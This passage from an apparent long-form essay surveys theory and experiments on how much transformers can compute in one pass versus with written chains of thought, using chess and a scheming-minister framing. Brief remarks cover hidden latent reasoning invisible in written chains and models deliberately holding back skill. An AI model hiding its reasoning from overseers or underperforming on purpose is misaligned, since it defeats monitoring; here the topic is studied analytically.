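The restriction to even permutations matters because, with all 120 permutations, a circuit could count the odd shuffles to work out whether the final order is even or odd. That would leave 60 candidates and give a ceiling of 1/60, twice the guessing rate of 1/120. The choice of inputs also matters. If almost every list contained at most three shuffles that moved any cups, a shallow circuit could pick those out and combine them. The ceiling would then be close to 1, although some lists would still be too hard for the circuit.

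He and colleagues derive three theorems from the observation that any fixed number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit. For example, three passes through 80 layers make 240 layers, regardless of input length.

Under the *Necessity* theorem, a model's accuracy is at most the ceiling if someone replaces its chain of thought with text that does not depend on what the chain contained, such as filler, random tokens or the question repeated. This follows because the discarded chain has no influence on the answer, which leaves only a shallow step that produces the replacement and a single pass that reads it. Together these form a shallow circuit. If someone burns the minister's table before he reads it back, he can only guess on long lists, however well the model was trained.

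*Depth* limits how well a shallow computation can imitate the chain. Let η be the average total variation distance between the imitated chains and the real ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of chains, so it is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they have no chain in common. Then

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η.

To prove this, He and colleagues replace the model's chains with the imitator's. That lowers the accuracy by at most η, and by Necessity the result cannot exceed the ceiling, so for a minister who always gets the cups right, η is at least about 59/60 on long lists. No fixed number of passes can produce anything like his table, so no training method can compress it into a fixed number of tokens either. He and colleagues conjecture that the chain must grow at least in proportion to n / log n, but have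 proved only that the number of steps that build on one another must grow without limit.

*Locality* implies that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. This follows because the model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, and that pass is such a circuit. In the minister's table, the answer is the last row. None of the three theorems requires the chain to be honest or readable by people.

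### Erasing the chain in practice

He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers trained from scratch. Networks with four layers learned to write the running product for the cups and were right every time on lists of up to 128 shuffles. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template cut accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the same as guessing. Other networks were trained partly by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On 32 shuffles, they were right 71% to 80% of the time with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% of the time without them.

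They also trained networks to answer without a chain of tokens, using the correct order after every shuffle as a training target. Two layers were enough to track about 8 shuffles, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Accuracy collapsed on longer lists. This is the most direct evidence that depth limits what a single pass can compute, although the deeper networks also had more weights.

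When the chain contained only every second order, or fewer, the networks did no better than guessing. This failure must come from training rather than from a limit on what a pass can compute, because the theorems are consistent with a chain of half the length. A pass can easily combine two shuffles with the previous order, since there are only 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 cases to store.

The 60-mark dial is an easier task, with a ceiling of 1, because a shallow circuit can add up the turns. Networks trained to use a chain on it still fell to guessing when the chain was erased. A drop after erasure therefore proves that the model relied on its chain, but not that the task required one.

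The same happened with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. He and colleagues described the cup problem to them in words, as an object that turns between 60 named orientations. When it could write up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, solved 62% of problems with 4 turns, 29% with 8 and 4% with 16. If each turn had the same chance of an error, the 62% would predict about 38% at 8 turns and 15% at 16, so accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would explain. The token limit may be part of the reason. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length, and all did equally badly on the dial. He and colleagues report that they had expected the models to still solve the dial problem after erasure.

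Nobody knows how much ordinary mathematics a model can do without writing out its reasoning. He and colleagues replaced the reasoning chains of Qwen3-32B and three smaller models with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and between 13% and 33% of the answers were still correct. They also tested Qwen3-32B this way on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, where its accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. He and colleagues interpret the MATH-500 problems that were still answered correctly as those a model can solve without serial computation. That may be an underestimate, because the models had learned to answer after reasoning in writing and here had to answer after a page of filler.

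Results from partly damaged chains fit Locality well. Given the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems. The correct answer already appeared in the retained text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because one sentence still contained the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them all.

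### How power grows with the length of the chain

The ceiling applies to every transformer that answers without a chain of tokens that grows with the input length n. Other theorems describe what some transformer can do with such a chain, and the chain's length is decisive. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the set of solvable problems depends on how the chain grows with n.

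| Chain length | For n = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log₂ n | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

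The second row shows a later, tighter result that Kolaitis and Sengupta report. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that a chain this short stays within what a computer can do with very little working memory. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads each symbol. A machine that tracks the cups needs 60 states, one for each order.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the lower half of the table by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step, the machine reads a symbol on a tape, writes one and moves left or right. The transformer has no tape, so each token of the chain records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get that position, looks for the last time the machine was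 there, and reads what it wrote. One token is enough for one step of the machine. Conversely, a chain of t tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result with circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A chain of T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, because each token can give the output of one gate and later tokens can look up the outputs they need. In their experiments, which included a version of the cup problem, networks with a chain succeeded once they had a few layers, while networks without one needed many layers or failed completely.

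These theorems prove only that some setting of the weights can do the computation, and training may never find it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also relies on an idealised kind of attention and small changes to the standard design, and they doubt that running a large model for such long chains would be practical.

### Reasoning without words

A model can also gain serial depth through latent reasoning, in which it passes its internal numbers back to itself as input instead of turning them into a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a computation as a network of small operations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones. A written chain can handle one operation at a time, so its length grows with the total number of operations, whereas a latent loop can handle all operations at the same level together, so the number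 of loops grows only with the number of levels.

In the example of the minister's helpers, combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 operations but only 10 rounds, so a chain would need about 1,000 tokens and a latent loop about 10 repetitions. Xu and Sato's loop uses fewer iterations, but it needs a larger model and more computation in each one. However, because the software samples a chain's tokens at random, a chain can estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly, which a latent loop without randomness may be unable to do.

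The ceiling still applies to reasoning in latent states. He and colleagues extend their lemma to this case and find that a fixed number of loops, like a fixed number of passes, is a shallow circuit. A latent state can carry far more information than a token, which holds only about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, so a task may need fewer steps. For the cups, the number of steps must still grow with the list. A character whose model reasons this way could do long serial work that never appears in the text, so the length of its written reasoning does not always indicate its serial depth.

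### External memory and universality

All real models read a limited amount of text at a time. If such a model always gives the same output for the same text, it has only finitely many possible states, so it is a finite-state machine, although an enormous one. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an external memory removes this limit.

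Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without changing its weights. A short program fetched a prompt from a memory of named entries and gave it to the model. The model replied with instructions, such as to set an entry to 1, and the program stored the new values and fetched the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation given the right program and enough tape. The model could receive only a finite number of different prompts, so he could check its output for each one. If every output is correct, the system imitates the Turing machine exactly for as long as it runs.

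Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini criticised this result in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) because it needed outside software to manage the exchange of data between the model and its memory. They argued that a model can be universal without a separate memory. It can write an arbitrarily long text and move its limited context window along it, using the text as its tape.

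A system can be universal without being good at planning. In the 2023 system, the model only applies if-then rules, and any intelligence is in the program on the tape. The palace cook with 15 rule cards and unlimited paper would also be a universal computer, but he would still need a program that computes a good plot to take the throne. The result also doesn't limit running time, and a universal machine this small may take an enormous number of steps to do a simple calculation. Memory helps real agents in more ordinary ways, by storing facts and plans that no longer fit in the context.

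### What the bounds mean for characters

None of these works is about characters, but the necessity result applies to them because it holds for every transformer, task and input distribution, and a prompt is only part of the input. If someone writes the prompt before the conjuror picks the shuffles, the words "you are a disloyal minister" contain no information about the cups. A plotter and a loyalist who must name the final order immediately therefore have the same maximum chance of being right, 1/60 on long lists. Each scores 5.9 / 60, or about 0.1 bits, on average, the same as someone guessing. If they may write out the running product, each could in principle score the full 5.9 bits.

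The ceiling is independent of the goal only if both characters need the same answer. It depends on the task, and a goal can change the task. A minister who wants to mislead the king only has to name a wrong order, and he succeeds 59 times in 60 without following the cups.

Even where the theorems set the same upper limit for two characters, the characters may perform differently below it. No theorem rules out a model that tracks 30 shuffles in a single pass when playing the loyalist but only two when playing the plotter. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, warns against confusing theoretical capacity with what a trained model has learned, and against treating a failure as proof that the architecture could not have succeeded. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting these theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field.

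The bounds are also asymptotic, so they hold only once the input is long enough, and the required length can be very large. A network that did one round of pairing in each layer would need only 10 layers for 1,024 shuffles, and 80 layers would cover more shuffles than any text could contain. Similarly, a proof that needs no conjecture shows that if a network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, one pass fails to tell whether a row of coins has an odd number of heads when the row is long enough. Yet 15 of the 18 small networks that He and colleagues trained to do this without a chain were almost always right on rows of up to 256 coins.

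Qwen3-32B is much deeper than those networks, yet it could not combine even four turns without its chain. At the lengths that occur in practice, a model can do far less in one pass than its depth would allow, and the theorems don't rule out one character doing better than another anywhere in that gap. Nobody has calculated an upper limit for most of what a plotter has to do, such as forging a letter or persuading a guard.

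## Experiments on reasoning with and without written steps

A trained model may do much less in one pass than the theorems allow, so experiments are needed to measure how much it works out before writing anything and how much the writing adds. The simplest experiment is to ask the model the same question twice, once with room to reason and once with room only for an answer. Another method is to change the numbers inside the model during a pass and check whether its answer changes.

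### Answers with and without room to reason

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared reasoning with and without written steps in three open-weight models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion. Kurtulush publicly registered the hypotheses in May 2026, after seeing the smallest model's accuracy on two of the five benchmarks.

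Each model answered 164 questions on HumanEval and 800 on each of the other benchmarks. In the reasoning condition, it could write up to 2,048 tokens. In the other condition, the prompt asked for a direct answer, and the software cut off the output at the cap shown in the table.

| Benchmark | Cap without reasoning | Qwen-32B without | Qwen-32B with | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
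| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 32 tokens | 39.9% | 93.8% | 54 to 68 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 64 | 31.9% | 87.3% | 55 to 68 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 32 | 82.0% | 84.4% | 2.4 to 4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32 | 94.5% | 95.2% | 0 to 3.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 256 | 62.2% | 85.4% | −28.7 to 23.2 |

Written reasoning greatly improved scores in mathematics but barely changed them on the multiple-choice questions, where Kurtulush had expected it to lower them. This fits an earlier meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, in which 95% of the gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. So a character who has to reply in one line can probably state a fact about as well as one who writes out its reasoning, but will be much worse at arithmetic.

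The programming results are harder to interpret. A cap of 256 tokens leaves room for a whole function, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first. Explaining first helped the two larger models but lowered the smallest one's score by 28.7 points, which Kurtulush could not account for.

Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by an estimate of how many steps each one needs, using the number of equations for MATH and calculator steps for GSM8K. These are the results for Qwen-32B:

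| Estimated steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, without reasoning | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, with reasoning | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K, without reasoning | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy with reasoning barely fell as the number of steps increased, which suggests that the steep drop without reasoning didn't happen because longer problems are harder in other ways. On GSM8K the sharp drop comes after about three steps, although the model has 64 layers. The last GSM8K column covers only 14 problems, and the model solved one without reasoning and 13 with it. Kurtulush reports a similar decline for HumanEval, but those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 16% without reasoning, while the study reports 62.2% elsewhere, so at least one of them must be wrong.

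The design has other weaknesses. The models are small and date from 2024. The cap removes most of the room for reasoning but does not limit the model to a single pass, since a 32-token answer takes 32 passes. The reasoning condition also gives the model more computation of every kind, and Kurtulush acknowledges that a general benefit from more computation would explain the results equally well.

Models may also score high without reasoning because the test questions were in their training data (contamination). No system clearly beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge when it appeared in 2018, but these models score 82% to 95% on it without reasoning. But memorised answers probably do not explain the gap in mathematics. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and reasoning still added 60 to 65 points.

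The theorem that motivated the study gives no support at these lengths. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L dependent steps if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the prompt. The proof needs no unproved conjecture, but for the smallest model the condition holds only when n is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush therefore treats the theorem as motivation only, and the evidence for a limit on practical models comes from the measurements.

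### Two facts in one pass

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the queen was born. To answer immediately, the model has to retrieve the country before it can retrieve the capital. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments by Biran and colleagues that found this order inside language models. Earlier layers identified the country, and later layers used it to find the capital.

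Many failures happened because the model identified the country too late. Biran and colleagues copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the layers from there, which corrected some of the errors. This is good evidence that a model can store both facts and still have too few layers left to combine them.

Correct answers can also make a model appear to reason more in a forward pass than it does. The model may associate the queen with a famous city without ever representing the country. Pan and colleagues report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts.

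### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a better place to look for planning because an engine can determine the best line of play. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that normally combines a neural network with a search algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The network processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so researchers can change its internal representation of one square at a time.

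The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board that changed the network's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board.

Late in the pass, the square where the immediate move would land mattered most, as expected. But in layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the odds of the correct move by the equivalent of its probability falling from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the remaining squares, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%.

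Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing the single attention value that links these squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a small classifier to read the later move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Because the classifier changes nothing inside the network, it shows only that the information is present, but the two interventions show that the network uses it.

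Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied one line of play in positions chosen for their difficulty and did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, and found only a weak signal at the seventh. Cruz also found that in puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares of one often led the network to choose the other. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, switched off individual internal features in a newer Leela network and found largely separate pathways for different candidate moves, all running in the same pass.

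This parallel processing can still miss something simple. In one of Lin and colleagues' positions, the queen can give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern. Even a very shallow search would have found the checkmate.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this happens often. They read off the move the older Leela network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move, frequently a sacrifice, and the final layers replaced it with a safer one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was still working in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers in the second-to-last layer to give less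 weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

A network can therefore compute a good answer and output a worse one without being asked to play badly. A character's poor move alone doesn't show that the model could not find a better one, or that it was deliberately holding back.

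### Planning a rhyme

The clearest comparable result in a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

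When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" but did not rhyme. The interventions changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, so the model was using the planned word to build the line.

The plan covers only a handful of words, but it means a character's next few words can depend on a goal that hasn't yet appeared in the text. A plotter's polite opening might already be leading to a request. Showing plans that last for pages would take other experiments.

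### Stored skill and fresh search

An experienced chess player may recognise that an attack will work, or may work it out by trying moves mentally. Recognising it takes stored skill, which a neural network gains in training and holds in its weights. Working it out is fresh search, which means generating possible continuations from the current position, evaluating them and comparing the results. More time makes a search stronger, but it doesn't improve a judgment that a network produces in one fixed pass.

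In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how far training can replace search during play in chess. They used the search engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a network with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move separately and picks the best, without examining the opponent's replies.

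The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Because it tended to play indecisively in winning positions, Stockfish chose its move when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks grandmasters, since online ratings run high and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls.

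Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of their network while keeping the number of weights constant. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so extra layers stopped helping at about 16. Shallower networks did much worse, although one with 4 layers scored below one with 2. The researchers did not intervene inside the network, so their result cannot show whether it looks ahead.

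In the same tournament, Leela's move-choosing network had a rating of 2292 on its own. A second Leela network, which evaluates positions, reached 2418 by comparing the positions after each legal move. The full program, which combines move choice and position evaluation in a search of 400 rollouts per move, reached 2858. The skill stored in the networks can be very strong, but search adds a great deal to it. The full program's lead of 440 points over the stronger network corresponds to an expected score of about 93%.

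Tests on unfamiliar positions give further evidence of this difference. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best moves, on data that excluded positions with extra queens and other arrangements that only pawn promotion can produce. The network chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves 94% of the time on ordinary test positions, 43% on positions with extra pieces, and 14% on artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks. It still played legal moves on 97% of the boards with extra pieces and 90% of the crowded ones. Its grasp of the rules carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its judgment of good moves did.

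Attempts to strengthen a single pass have produced modest gains so far. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong Leela network further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, with little change in playing strength. In almost all the newly solved puzzles, the network had previously ranked the right move second or third. Training on puzzles alone improved puzzle-solving the most but lowered playing strength by about 260 points, so success at one kind of test can be a poor predictor of how well a character would play a whole game.

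A language model can also try to search in words, by writing out candidate moves and replies. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess in this way. Stockfish was then rated 3652 on a list of computer engines. Being able to write out a search is of limited use to a character if the underlying model misjudges the positions it writes about.

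### Filler and pause tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots that a model processes before it answers, add parallel computation but no serial steps. They should therefore help when a task splits into many independent checks, but help little when each step needs the result of the last.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 items has 220 triples, and each can be checked independently. With a string of dots before the answer, the networks solved lists that they could not solve otherwise. But they learned to use the dots only when their training also included worked examples that broke the task into parallel checks.

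Goyal and colleagues (2023) had obtained a related result with a special pause token in a language model with 1 billion weights. Pauses improved performance on most of the tasks tested when the model was trained with the token during both pre-training and fine-tuning. Adding the token only during fine-tuning gave much less consistent results. A model evidently has to learn to use the extra passes that pauses provide.

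Some recent models seem to have learned, without special training, to benefit from extra text that contains no reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a sequence of counting numbers came before the answer. Repeating the problem several times helped by a similar amount. Older models had shown no such benefit.

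These gains are compatible with the necessity theorem in *Ceiling of a Task*. Real models in a single pass are usually far below the ceiling, and extra parallel work can bring them closer to it. A character made to recite a proverb before answering might therefore check a few more possibilities, but it could not follow a long series of dependent events.

### How accuracy changes with the length of reasoning

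Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make better use of a long chain of thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it worked solutions first. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Training changed both the weights and the length of the reasoning, so it's unclear from this result how much each contributed to the improvement.

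Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) came closer to separating them in *L1*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a token budget stated in the prompt, and then varied the budget. Accuracy in mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Adding 500 tokens to a budget of 500 would therefore bring about the same gain as adding 4,000 to a budget of 4,000. The rise must flatten by the time accuracy reaches 100%, and it can flatten much earlier.

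In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on another model's written reasoning instead of using reinforcement learning. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 50% to 57% but levelled off early, and with too many extensions the model began to repeat itself.

Comparing long answers with short ones can be misleading, because models tend to write more about harder problems. In Kurtulush's study, the average reasoning chain on MATH grew from 558 tokens for one-step problems to 839 for problems with seven or more steps. Longer chains could therefore be less accurate on average even if every extra token helped. A fair test has to vary the length on the same problems, as Aggarwal and Welleck did.

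Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned, because they began to use the irrelevant numbers in their answers.

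## Experiments that ask for a stronger or weaker character

A prompt can state a character's ability as well as its goals. Stating the ability is called skill conditioning, and an operator can do it in words ("you are an expert in law") or with a special token that stands for a level of ability. If asking for a stronger character always produced one, the prompt would largely set the limit on a character's power; otherwise, the limit would come from the model's training or the computation it can use. This is easiest to test in chess, because regular players have numerical ratings and websites keep billions of games by players of every level.

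### How chess ratings work

Most chess ratings use a system that Arpad Elo devised. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 50%. A player who is 100 points ahead expects 64%, one who is 200 points ahead 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead 91%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so ratings are a logarithmic scale, as bits are.

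The formula can also be used to estimate a player's strength from their results. Someone who scores 11% against opponents rated 2500 has performed like a player rated about 2136, whatever their official rating. Researchers rate chess programs this way, by having them play opponents with known ratings.

### The same requested player with more search

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a program called Allie that simulates a human player of any requested rating. Allie is a transformer with 355 million weights. The team trained it on 91 million fast games that people played on Lichess, treating each game as a text whose words are moves.

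Two strength tokens, one for each player, come before the first move. A separate token for every rating would have worked badly, because few games involve any one exact rating and the network would have had to learn that 1500 lies close to 1505. The team instead mixed two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for a rating of 3000:

token for rating k = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

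A request for a 2500-rated player is therefore one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong.

For every position, the network gives a probability for each next move, predicts how many seconds a person would think, and forecasts who will win. Allie can play using the move probabilities alone, but the other two outputs allow it to search. A search algorithm explores lines of play that the move probabilities suggest, uses the win forecasts to evaluate the positions they lead to, and gradually concentrates on the promising lines. The number of search rollouts is proportional to the predicted thinking time. For example, if the search ran 10 rollouts per predicted second, a position with a predicted thinking time of 2 seconds would get 20 rollouts, and one with 12 seconds would get 120.

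The team tested four versions and an older program on Lichess, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table shows how each version did against opponents rated about 2500. The last column converts the ratings with Elo's formula.

| Version of Allie | How it chooses a move | Rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | At random, by the network's probabilities | 2136 | 11% |
| Greedy | The most probable move | 2260 | 20% |
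| Fixed search | 50 rollouts for every move | 2318 | 26% |
| Adaptive search | 50 rollouts on average, more where people think longer | 2528 | 54% |

All four versions used the same weights and, against these opponents, were asked for a player of about the same strength. With the request alone, the character lost heavily to the people he was supposed to equal. Adding the adaptive search raised his rating by 392 points, which multiplies his odds by nearly ten. If we ignore draws and take the sampled version as the baseline, a win counts as 3.2 bits, and the character averages about 1.7 bits per game with adaptive search, compared with 0.35 for the sampled version.

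The greedy version gained 124 points without any search, through the sharpening effect from the *Transcendence* experiments. The effect is useful, but here it closed only a third of the gap.

Playing strength also depends on where the program searches. The fixed and adaptive versions averaged the same number of rollouts, but the adaptive version was rated 210 points higher. That difference is too large to be luck. If the games were spread evenly over the programs and over 200-point bands of opponents, each program played about 190 games per band, which gives each rating a margin of error of very roughly 50 points.

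Allie still played like a human rather than an engine when search was added. Its top-ranked move matched the one a person had played 55.9% of the time with search and 55.7% without it. For players rated 2300 and above, search improved the predictions. This makes sense if strong players find some moves by calculation that the network does not reproduce in one pass.

The search did much less for a weak character. When Allie simulated an 1100-rated player against opponents rated about 1100, adaptive search raised its rating only from 1134 to 1196. That raises the expected score from 55% to 63%, which could be partly chance. The gain may be small because the search explores the moves that the network expects from such a player, and so spends much of its time on poor ones. The same rollouts would then give a weak character less power than a strong one, even though both want to win.

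One pass can be enough for stronger chess than Allie plays without search. The searchless network from Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from an engine, rated far higher on Lichess than Allie did without search, and it had fewer weights. Allie learned only from human games, and Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of its network barely improved its predictions because there were too few games to learn from. Search made up for a weakness in Allie that different training might have fixed in the weights.

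### Asking for a famous player

Instead of giving a rating, an operator could name someone very strong. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, tried this by training and by prompting.

Badanin first trained a network to predict moves in 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800, and then trained it further on games that included stronger players. The resulting base model scored a rating of 1890 against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal 2000. He then made 14 copies, none of which used search, and trained each on the moves of one master. Ten of the masters are current players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and four are historical, including Bobby Fischer and Judit Polgar.

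After 1,000 games each against the same engine, the copies had ratings between 1850 and 1910, all within 40 points of the base model's 1890. The Carlsen copy was rated 1903, a difference within the margin of error, so learning from the best player in the world did not make the character measurably stronger. Carlsen's official rating is 2823.

The copies also picked up little of their masters' style. They predicted their own master's moves in new games at most 3.2 percentage points more often than the base model, and the Fischer copy did slightly worse than the base. Badanin concludes that the copies mostly failed. The largest collection of one master's games held about 2 million positions, compared with 78 billion in the original training. The Nakamura copy came closest to the master it imitated and was also the weakest, with a rating of 1850.

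The narrow range of ratings is less surprising because Badanin ruled out large changes in strength in advance. He tried several training recipes on Nakamura's games and kept only those that stayed within 75 points of the base. But every recipe whose rating he reports made the copy weaker, so this rule apparently did not exclude a stronger copy of Nakamura.

A second branch of the project uses requests in ordinary language. Badanin used language models to write five descriptions of playing style for each of 30 million game records, and trained the network to play in the style described. The network learned to follow instructions about what to do. When prompted to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 89% of games, up from 13%, and further training raised the share to 94%.

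Asking the network to play better or worse had no effect. With "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose", its rating stayed at about 1794, the same as with no prompt. Badanin attributes this to the training data, where every described player was rated at least 2200, so no description accompanied weak play. Only prompts that named particular bad habits lowered the rating. For example, "Move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat" lowered it to 1605.

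Allie could respond to a request for an 1100-rated player because every game in its training data came with a rating. For the network in *CHSM8*, the words "800 rated" carried no information about which moves would follow. Skill conditioning depends on the label predicting the behaviour, and even a label that predicts it well cannot add ability the model did not learn in training.

### Ratings from different tests

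The ratings of 1890 for Badanin's base model and 2136 for Allie do not show which is stronger, because Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 300 points to every player in a group would not change the formula's predictions for games within that group. The same rating can therefore correspond to different strengths in two groups that never play each other. A program can also do better against one kind of opponent than against another. The network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people on Lichess, 2299 against other programs, and 2505 against the limited Stockfish in Badanin's tests.

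Even ratings against the same opponent can be misleading. In those tests, a small language model with a shallow search was rated 2001, 111 points above the base model. Elo's formula predicts that the base model would score 35% against it, but the base model scored 57.5% over 1,000 games. The limited Stockfish mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, and some programs are better at exploiting those mistakes. When Badanin fitted a single set of ratings to all the matches, his own models rose by about 115 points.

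Comparisons within one study are much safer. Allie played on the same website against similar opponents with and without search, which added 392 points, and the 14 masters all faced the same engine.

### What the weak character leaves unused

When a strong model simulates a beginner at chess, the beginner may play badly for one of two reasons. The model may not detect a threat to its queen, or it may detect the threat and still choose a move a beginner would make. In the second case, the model still has the ability to play better than the character does.

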